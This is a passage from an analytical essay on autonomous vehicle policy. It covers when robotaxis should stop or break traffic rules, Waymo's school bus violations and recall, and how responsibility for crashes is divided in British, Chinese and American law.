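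Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the study by saying people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for crashes, but the public has no comparable data on stops. On present evidence, the fleet has had roughly 139 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, which far outweighs the known harm from its stops. This is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road, but it doesn't justify letting them stop anywhere, because a car can avoid crashes and also get out of an ambulance's way.

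### Choosing where to stop

A designer can treat stopping as one option among several and score each one, as planners already do with trajectories. A simple version for a car at a dark signal would be

cost = risk of moving + obstruction per minute × expected minutes stopped

With invented figures, the costs for three waiting times are:

| Option | Risk of moving | Obstruction per minute | Cost if help takes 30 s | Cost if it takes 12 min | Cost if it takes 40 min |
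|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the lane | 0 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 80 |
| Pull over and wait at the kerb | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Take turns and go | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Waiting in the lane is best if help comes quickly, pulling over is best if it takes 12 minutes, and driving on is best if it takes 40. A car with a fixed rule to wait would stay in the lane in all three cases. The obstruction figure would depend on the place, the traffic and who is nearby. If an ambulance is behind the car, the figure might rise from 2 a minute to 50, and the car should pull over even if help is only 30 seconds away. To use the formula, the car needs an estimate of the waiting time, which the company could work out from the length of the queue and send to the car.

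The same formula applies to the Cruise crash. If somebody may be under the car, the risk of moving might be 1,000, and the car should stay put for hours if necessary. But Cruise's system had registered a side impact, so a formula using its data would have put the risk of moving far too low. This is a good reason to combine the score with a constraint, such as Koopman's rule that a car must not move until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Scoring suits an ordinary junction, where the estimates are tolerable and a mistake usually just causes a delay. A fixed rule is safer after a collision, because the estimates are poor and moving by mistake can kill someone.

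Somebody also has to decide how bad it is to block each kind of place. An earlier version of a California bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, offers a starting point. It listed the places that a stopped vehicle must clear: travel lanes, crossings, junctions, bus and cycle lanes, emergency routes, disabled parking spaces and fire hydrants. The limit was 5 minutes for a car that could still drive and 30 minutes for one that needed towing or staff on site.

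The state has set a looser limit for emergencies. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the fine applies when the obstruction lasts more than 30 minutes. A company would be fined for the ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, but not for a fire engine held up for 25. A charge that rose with every minute would give companies a reason to clear the road sooner and would correspond to the obstruction term in the formula.

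Smith would add a minimum standard of safety to SAE's definition of a minimal-risk condition. He says a vehicle that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably belongs at Level 3. This would give manufacturers a strong reason to make their cars stop more safely, since they need Level 4 to sell rides without a driver. The standard would still need exceptions, because after a crash like Cruise's, a car should stay where it is, even in the middle of the lane.

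### The data that would settle the question

California has begun to collect some of the necessary data. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, operators with more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter must report every time a vehicle is stationary when it should be moving. Most of this information is not public. In January 2026, Waymo claimed confidentiality for its figures on the power cut, then released the totals three weeks later but maintained the claim. San Francisco has asked the regulator to publish the number, duration and location of such stops.

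Those three facts would show how much road the cars block, and for how long. To judge whether stopping was the right choice, researchers would also need to know why each car stopped, how long remote staff took to respond, who was held up, and whether anybody ran into the stationary car. They would need the same information about human drivers, whose cars also break down and get in the way of ambulances. And they would have to estimate what would have happened if the automated car had driven on or pulled over, for instance by replaying each stop in simulation.

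The power cut allows a rough first comparison of the harm and benefit of stopping. Robotaxis are known to have held up three emergency crews that day, or about one for every 530 recorded stops. The city thinks its records miss many incidents, so the true rate may be higher. These delays have to be weighed against the crashes that the cars avoided by waiting for confirmation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but neither of its accounts gives the number of crossings made with confirmation, or the number of crashes and near misses with and without it. If the cars that crossed without confirmation had crashes and near misses no more often than the others, most of the waiting did not make anyone safer.

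## When should a vehicle break a traffic rule?

A car that never breaks a traffic rule will sometimes have to stop where stopping does harm. But pedestrians and other drivers rely on the rules to predict what the car will do, so breaking them too readily is also dangerous. How willing people would be to let it break a rule depends largely on its reason.

### Four reasons, from most to least accepted

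| Reason | Who gains | What rules and companies allow |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a crash | Everyone the crash would endanger | UN Regulation No. 157 lets a car swerve out of its lane if that is at least as safe as braking |
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | The people the crew is going to help | Authorities want cars to make way, but it is less clear which rules a car may break to do so |
| To get round an obstruction | Passengers and the traffic behind | Waymo's cars cross a double line, while German law makes the car stop and ask a person |
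| To keep pace with traffic | Mostly people in a hurry | The British draft principles require cars to obey speed limits |

Hardly anyone objects when a car crosses a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a falling load. Suryana and colleagues call the UN's standard crash-avoidance scenarios ethically straightforward because everyone benefits when the car avoids the collision.

People also agree that a car should make way for an ambulance, but at a red light this may mean edging into a junction where others are crossing. In California, companies must direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an electronic order, according to the California DMV. A car that is boxed in might have to cross a line to comply. But cars still have trouble with simpler instructions, such as police signals, and a car that can misread those is not well placed to judge when a siren justifies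 crossing a red light. At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police signalled them to, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Opinion is more divided over obstructions, as it was among the Delft experts asked about crossing the double line to pass the cyclist.

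Keeping pace with traffic has the least support of the four reasons for breaking a rule, since its main benefit is saving time. Even people who bend the rules themselves can hesitate to let a car do it. A San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs told the *Wall Street Journal* that she didn't entirely trust Waymo's cars to judge the risk. This ranking is based on a comparison of rules, company statements and a few interviews, and polling the same people about all four reasons might change it.

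### Waymo's more assertive cars

In 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's robotaxis had become less polite. Bindley (2025) collected their accounts for the *Journal* in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Two of the cars zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel. Another avoided waiting its turn at a four-way stop by setting off alongside the car next to it, then changed lanes without signalling. A frequent passenger, whose robotaxi had once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, said the robotaxis now manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver.

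These are anecdotes, but Waymo confirmed that it had changed the software. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, would not comment on particular incidents, but he said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because this was necessary for expanding in such a busy city. He said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and gave the example of a stopped delivery truck. A driver may not cross a double yellow line but also may not obstruct traffic. A human would go round the truck, so Waymo's cars now do too. At stop signs, however, the company says it designs its cars to stop fully, though one resident had heard from a friend about a car that rolled through one.

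It is hard to tell whether the new driving style is safer. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure includes years of more cautious driving, and the independent insurance study of its crashes used data only up to 2024. Comparing crashes on the same streets before and after each software release would be more informative.

Some violations seem to have no good reason. In September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make a U-turn where a sign prohibited it. They pulled the car over and spoke to a Waymo operator through its speaker, but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver (Har, 2025, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*).

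### How California police cite a driverless car

Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
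2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed or operating area, or the weather in which it operates. These measures deter a large company much more than an ordinary traffic fine does.

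The procedure also lets officials judge a violation afterwards. An officer could cite a robotaxi for crossing a double line to pass a delivery truck, and the department would then have to decide whether the truck justified crossing. But officers can cite only what they see, so the number of notices will depend partly on where they patrol.

### The school buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are turned off. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened its first inquiry in October 2025 based on one media report from Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car drove past the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter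 quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In the recalled version, the error happened as follows:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
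2. The software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still showing its stop signals.

The features were not new, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior, and the new predictions caused it to treat itself as blocking the bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

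The violations continued, and at least one involved human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it, and nobody was hit.

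The NTSB has since added a 25 March violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman wrote that the recall had not fully solved the problem and expected the final report to take one to two years.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus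 Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has kept the incident total confidential, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the problem is shrinking.

### The competent and careful driver

The main safety standard in both the UN and the British rules is a comparison with a good human driver. Under the UN regulation, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also demonstrate in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that the system complies with traffic rules, according to UN News (2026). These two requirements can conflict when a careful driver would break a traffic rule. The system also may not rely on software that modifies itself in real time, as the law firm Bennett Jones notes in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. A car therefore can't learn to bend rules from the traffic around it,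 and its developer must build in any flexibility to do so.

The UN has reference models that calculate how a good driver would respond when another vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, or a vehicle ahead brakes. Assessors can compare a system with these models on measures such as the time left before a collision. But Suryana and colleagues point out that the models don't cover everyday situations in which people's interests conflict. The standard is therefore most precise where people already agree about what the car should do.

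Britain's version is still a draft. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. It published ten draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the statement is due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The transport-technology group ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

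The draft sets the standard at "careful and competent" drivers, which is higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures would arrive only after officials had authorised the vehicle. The draft instead describes behaviour that assessors can test. People in the government's public workshops often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

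The standard is a rule, but applying it requires judgement. The first British principle requires vehicles to follow traffic law, the third requires "contextually appropriate" action to avoid harm, and the eighth requires safe interaction with emergency services. The draft does not rank them. If a robotaxi crosses a double line to pass a delivery truck, an assessor could object under the first principle or accept that a careful driver would do the same. The transport secretary makes this judgement when authorising the vehicle, before the situation arises, and may have to make it again after an incident.

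The draft is clearer about keeping pace with traffic. A developer that compares its vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, must use drivers who follow traffic rules. Evidence that most people on a road exceed the speed limit would therefore not justify a car that does the same.

The Austin case shows that even a vague standard can give a clear answer. Waymo's car did what five other vehicles did that morning, so a comparison with local drivers might have excused it. But a careful driver would have waited until the bus withdrew its stop arms.

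### Testing the arguments on the school bus

Supporters of letting automated vehicles break some traffic rules argue that vehicles that follow the rules rigidly surprise other people and block roads. Drivers expect the car in front of them to go round a stopped truck, and may try something dangerous if it doesn't. One respondent to an earlier British consultation warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious.

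This argument gives a car no reason to pass a school bus, because the law already tells everyone to expect it to wait, and the wait ends when the children have got on or off. The Austin violations also show how latitude can go wrong. Waymo's cars drove on because of a feature meant to stop them from blocking other vehicles. Supporters can fairly reply that the fault lay in the predictions, and that nobody had decided clearing the way was worth endangering a child. But latitude made the faulty predictions more dangerous, because a car with a fixed rule to wait while the stop arm is out would have stayed where it was, however badly it predicted what the bus would do.

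Opponents of letting automated vehicles break traffic rules point out that a fleet repeats one software choice everywhere. Repetition alone does not make a fleet worse than human drivers with the same error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus per school day and wrongly pass one in a thousand. The fleet would commit three violations a day, and so would 3,000 human drivers with that error rate. However, a software release can give many cars the same new fault at once, while human drivers don't all acquire a new fault in the same month. In Austin, one release changed the behaviour of every car that received it.

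A company can also correct a whole fleet quickly, and Waymo updated its cars within 12 days. Nobody could correct the five other drivers who passed the bus in January that way. But the later incidents weaken this defence. Either the fix was incomplete or the violations had other causes as well, such as the remote assistant's mistake.

This case gives only limited support to the objection that developers gain from speed. Waymo had a commercial reason to make its cars more assertive, since Ludwick said this was necessary for expansion. But the feature behind the recall was meant to help other vehicles, and there is no evidence that Waymo accepted violations to save time. Its response to the school district is more relevant. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when students were usually picked up and dropped off, and in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025)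 asked whether the company would comply. Waymo's car was on the road at pick-up time on 12 January. The company would have lost some trips by pausing at those hours, while the children bore the risk of its carrying on.

That also makes the objection from consent hard to answer here. Children getting off a bus have not agreed to let a company test how well its software recognises a stop arm, and they are among the people least able to protect themselves if it fails. The objection is weaker when a car crosses a double line on an empty road, because its own passengers are the most exposed. It becomes stronger if the car can't see far enough ahead, because an oncoming driver would share the risk without having agreed to it.

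These arguments support giving a car some latitude to break a rule when it can check that nobody else will bear much of the risk. They support very little latitude when the rule protects people who may be hidden from the car's sensors, such as a child who could step out from in front of a stopped school bus.

### Tested exceptions or a safety case

In November 2026, Tsipursky proposed that the first American performance standards for automated vehicles, which NHTSA is developing, cover exceptional situations. Manufacturers would have to identify dangerous situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road layouts or the safety of people outside the car, and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each, including when its confidence drops. Remote assistants would have defined powers, and regulators would know how the company logs the assistants'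 decisions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority. The public would get a plain-language "safety contract" describing how the cars behave around school buses, blocked lanes and other predictable exceptions.

The alternative is to let each developer justify exceptions in its safety case, as the UN rules largely do. This can cover combinations of events that no standard list includes, and it can suit one city's streets better than a national test. But two companies can decide differently about crossing the same double line, and the public may not see their reasoning.

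A list would almost certainly have included school buses, but a simple test could easily have missed the fault because it appeared only in some encounters. A car that failed once in 1,000 encounters would pass 20 test runs in a row 98% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. That is practical in simulation, provided the simulator reproduces whatever caused the software to classify the car as blocking the bus. Testers would also have to repeat the tests with every software release, since the cars acquired this fault long after entering service.

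Detecting the January violation would have required a different kind of test. The car stopped correctly and sent a sensible question, so it might have passed a test of the car alone. Tsipursky's limits on remote assistants are more useful here. A standard could, for example, require a second person to confirm that a bus has no active signals before the car may move.

In principle, a safety case should have covered both failures by considering how new predictions would affect older features and what would happen if an assistant gave a wrong answer. A safety case also depends on the company noticing problems after release. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case of the software fault on 22 September 2025, but the company didn't start installing the fix until 5 November, and children were exposed to the fault in the meantime.

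Researchers could compare the two approaches by running the August 2025 software through school bus tests written by people who don't know what the fault was. If the tests caught the fault and the earlier release passed, that would be good evidence for requiring them. Regulators could also review the recalls so far and count how many failures involved situations that an independent panel would have listed beforehand, and how many involved situations that the developer's own safety case had covered. School buses, closed lanes and police hand signals are easy to foresee, which favours a list. If most future failures came from situations that nobody had listed, the case for relying on safety cases and monitoring would be stronger.

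They would also need the rate of violations per school bus encountered, before and after each software release. Austin's buses already carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and Waymo could supply the number of stopped buses its cars encountered. Collecting the same two figures for human drivers on the same routes would show whether the cars meet the standard of a careful driver or only match the other drivers on those routes.

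## Who answers for the choice?

A human driver who passes a stopped school bus is the obvious person to blame. When a Waymo car passed one in Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant had given it a wrong answer, engineers had designed it to act on that answer alone, and the company had sent it out at pick-up time. The assistant, the engineers and the company could all share the blame. In other cases, it is hard to find anyone to blame.

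### The responsibility gap

Suppose a Level 3 car swerves to avoid the load on the motorway and hits the motorcyclist, because its prediction software misjudged the motorcycle's speed. The person in the driving seat was reading, as the system allowed. The engineers trained the software on a vast amount of driving and could not have known that it would make this error. The car can't feel guilt or learn from being punished.

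In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap created by machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict what it will do. That is usually true of ordinary machines. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code, so its makers can't fully predict it, and it seems unjust to blame them for the result.

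The most practical reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. An engineer who can't foresee a particular crash can still foresee that a large fleet will sometimes misjudge a motorcycle. The company that puts the fleet on the road chooses to impose that risk, earns money from it, and can measure it or withdraw the cars. The German code of 2017 reflects this view by moving accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. The company's earnings and control over the risk are a good reason to make it pay for crashes, but a weaker reason to blame it, because a company that tested its cars thoroughly may have done nothing wrong.

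Other philosophers spread responsibility more widely. Sven Nyholm (2018) compares people and automated cars to a team in which the people are the senior partners, since they set the car's goals and can update or stop it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) point out that everyone who uses automated cars helps create the risk, and that luck determines whose car hits somebody. They suggest that users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims, but if a dozen teams and a million users each bear a small part of the responsibility, nobody may feel obliged to fix the fault. The tracing condition, which requires at least one person who can answer for the system, is meant to prevent this.

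Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the responsibility gap is actually four gaps. After a crash, there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people affected, and no official who has to account for it in public. Before the crash, nobody may have felt obliged to prevent it. Compensation alone fills none of these gaps. Danaher (2016) warns that people want to punish somebody for a serious harm and, if nobody suitable is available, may settle on a person who doesn't deserve it.

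### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe sentence

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which an autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand.

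The safety operator was the only person convicted over the death in the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody faced charges for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking, for the one-second delay, or for leaving one person to watch the road.

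But the operator's job was to watch the road, and she was looking down towards her phone instead. So the case fits only part of Elish's idea. She deserved some of the blame, but the criminal law placed all of it on her. Uber shares responsibility for its operators' complacency because it could have foreseen it.

The label would fit better if Uber had allowed her to look away and the system had then alerted her too late for her to do much. A court that convicted her in that case would have been punishing her for being in the driver's seat, not for anything she did wrong. Remote assistants could end up in the same position. The one in Michigan gave a wrong answer, but a fair inquiry would also have to examine how clear the video was, how long the assistant had to look at it and why one answer was enough.

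### What experiments show about blame

Awad and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, tested whether ordinary people shift blame in this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver watched and could override. Either could be a person or a machine, so the researchers could compare the same mistake made by each. The stories were of two main kinds:

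- **Bad intervention.** The primary driver was driving correctly, and the secondary driver overrode it and caused the death.
- **Missed intervention.** The primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to step in.

When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. This held whether the person was driving or supervising. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with faulty automation, and that national safety rules would control it better.

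The participants judged short, invented stories, and later findings are mixed. Liu and Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than the same crash caused by the human. The two results are compatible, since people could judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and less harshly when a person fails too. But a handover that goes wrong usually involves two failures, a late request and a poor response, so Awad and colleagues would expect people to blame the machine only lightly.

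### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is switched on, and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorisation. The company and its managers can also be prosecuted for hiding safety information or giving false information. The user still has duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

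The immunity has a time limit. When the car asks the user to take over, a transition period begins that must be long enough for the user to prepare. The car must keep driving itself during this period. If the user has not taken over by the end, the user regains a driver's legal duties, but the car must still be able to deal safely with the user's failure to respond.

Suppose the period is ten seconds. If the car hits a barrier four seconds after the request, while the user is still putting down a book, the user has committed no driving offence. If the user sleeps through all ten seconds and the car then stops badly in a live lane, the user may be liable for an offence, even though the company's software selected where to stop. The second result is harsh, but most people can stay awake and respond, so it isn't quite a moral crumple zone. It would become one if the period were too short for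 ordinary users.

### China's draft traffic law

China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law had its first reading on 25 August 2026. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling a traffic violation that occurs while the automated driving function is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) describes the rule as covering accidents, but the draft's wording covers violations. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the legislature took comments on the draft until 26 September.

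The rule places the burden of proof on the company. If a car runs a red light with the function active, the manufacturer must answer for it unless it can prove that the violation was unrelated to the function, for example because the driver pressed the accelerator. Zhang Li, a law professor quoted by 安 (2026) in *自动驾驶将正式入法*, interprets "handling" as more than paying a penalty, because the main purpose is to make companies improve their products. According to the *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, the police may retrieve the vehicle's data after a crash, and a risk assessment can lead to a suspension or recall.

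When the function is off, the draft treats the car like any other and holds the driver responsible. The same applies to cars that only have driver assistance, such as the Xiaomi in Tongling. Responsibility therefore depends on whether the function was active at the moment of the violation, and the draft has no rule for a system that disengages just before. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that liability during a handover is unresolved (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, 2026). In his example, the danger builds up while the system is driving, but the crash happens after a person has taken over. No rule yet sets how long a takeover may take or how well the person must perform it.

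Zheng also says the draft does not fully settle civil, product or criminal liability. Zhang thinks it may be too early for a traffic law to settle civil liability, because the law would have to add makers, operators and software developers to a system built around human drivers. That caution is reasonable for questions about who pays whom, but harder to defend for the handover, because Level 3 cars are designed to hand control back to the driver and China conditionally approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025.

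### The Benavides verdict

American courts have mostly dealt with responsibility case by case. The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla* happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a stop sign at about 100 km/h. The car hit a parked Chevrolet. It killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

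Two alleged defects reached the jury, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The first was that drivers could switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain. Tesla's instructions warned against using it except on controlled-access divided highways, but it worked on this two-lane road with a stop sign. The second was weak driver monitoring. When McGee ignored the warnings, the car switched Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then drive. This had happened 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that trip. An expert for the victims argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

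In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal).

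The split is in line with the experiments by Awad and colleagues, because the jury blamed the driver more than the car when both had failed. But McGee was speeding, had pressed the accelerator himself and had a duty to supervise, which is enough to explain his larger share without appealing to psychology. The punitive damages also make it hard to call the verdict lenient towards the carmaker.

In July, while Tesla's appeal was pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief asking the court to vacate the verdict. The business groups behind it object to a duty to install features that were not standard in the industry, and one of them, NetChoice, says the award holds a 2019 car to current standards. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to punish, and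 stresses that the jury found the driver mainly at fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million.

The argument about standards is somewhat persuasive on the longer lockout, if no other manufacturer had one in 2019. It is less persuasive on the first defect, because Tesla itself had decided which roads were unsuitable and told its customers. China's draft would require manufacturers to prevent activation outside the design conditions, but only for automated driving, not for assistance systems like Autopilot.

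### What each division rewards

| | Britain | China's draft | *Benavides* |
|---|---|---|---|
| System concerned | Authorised self-driving feature | Automated driving function | Level 2 driver assistance |
| Who answers while it is on | The authorised company, to the regulator | The manufacturer or importer, for violations | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% |
| Who answers after a takeover request | The company until the period ends or the user takes over | No specific rule | Does not apply, since the driver had to supervise throughout |

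These rules also influence how companies design the handover. Suppose a Level 3 car detects a hazard late. If it keeps control and brakes, there is a 2% chance of a crash. If it makes a last-second takeover request, the chance is 5%, because the driver will be confused. A crash would cost the victims $10 million. With these invented figures, the manufacturer's expected bill is:

| Liability rule | Keep control and brake | Hand over late |
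|---|---|---|
| The maker's liability ends at the request | $200,000 | $0 |
| The maker pays one third after the request | $200,000 | $167,000 |
| The maker stays fully liable after the request | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Under the first rule, the manufacturer saves money by handing control to the driver, however dangerous that is. Splitting the cost of a crash weakens this incentive, but a company that pays a third of the cost after a handover still saves money by handing over until the driver is three times as likely to crash as the car. The third rule is the only one under which the safer choice is always cheaper for the manufacturer.

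Punitive damages can change this calculation. Tesla's one-third share of the compensation implies that the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and the full award of $243 million is nearly twice that. A company that expected such awards regularly would be very reluctant to leave problems to the driver, but Tesla can't expect them regularly. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and Marquette Law School points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. The financial pressure therefore depends on whether the car hits a bystander, which has little to do with how well the car monitors its driver.

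Keeping the manufacturer liable throughout also gives it a reason to stop the car whenever the car is unsure, even if a driver with 30 seconds' notice would do better. The manufacturer seldom pays for the delay to those stuck behind the car, such as an ambulance crew. The rule therefore works better alongside a charge for blocking the road, such as one that rises with every minute. The rule may also lead companies to offer only Level 2 systems, since the driver bears most of the responsibility for those. That would be bad for safety if the cars were just as capable but their drivers stopped watching.

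The published timelines from Tempe and Tongling don't suggest that either company timed a handover to avoid blame. Companies also have other reasons to avoid late requests, including the risk of recalls and damage to their reputations. But late requests can still shift blame to drivers without anyone intending it. If a company attributes crashes after a disengagement to the driver, its engineers will have less data showing that their requests come too late, and less reason to look for it.

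### Grace periods and event records

A grace period removes most of the advantage of a late takeover request. If the manufacturer answers for any crash within ten seconds of handing over control, it gains nothing by doing so three seconds before impact. American crash reporting rules already work similarly, requiring companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Switching it off at the last moment therefore does not keep the crash out of the statistics.

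If the grace period ended as soon as the driver took the wheel, a driver who responded after two seconds would take on the blame sooner than one who waited nine. A fairer rule would judge a driver who took over during the period only by what a careful driver could have done from that moment, and leave the remaining responsibility with the manufacturer. Drivers would still have a reason to respond, because they would regain full responsibility when the period ended.

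Applying a grace period depends on an accurate record of when it began. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car must record when the system was switched on or off, when it made a takeover request and why, and when it began an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre. These times are precise only to the second, which is enough to check a ten-second period but not to reconstruct a case like Tempe, where the system disengaged a fraction of a second before the impact.

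Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre in Beijing, wants Chinese rules to require tamper-proof records of the system's state, the takeover time, the speed and the signals to the brakes and steering (刘 (2026), in *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理*). He would also place more of the burden of proof on the side that holds more information, usually the manufacturer. Under the current draft, that burden applies only while the function is active, so a driver who blames the system for switching off at the last second might have to prove it with data that the company controls. Zheng told Sixth Tone that manufacturers could tamper with the data, and that the rules on how long they must keep it need to be clearer. Similar concerns have arisen outside China. At the *Benavides* trial, it was suggested that Tesla had deleted crash data that its cars would normally keep. Ji notes that better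 records can also count against drivers, by showing that they ignored a request to take over or used the system where they shouldn't have.

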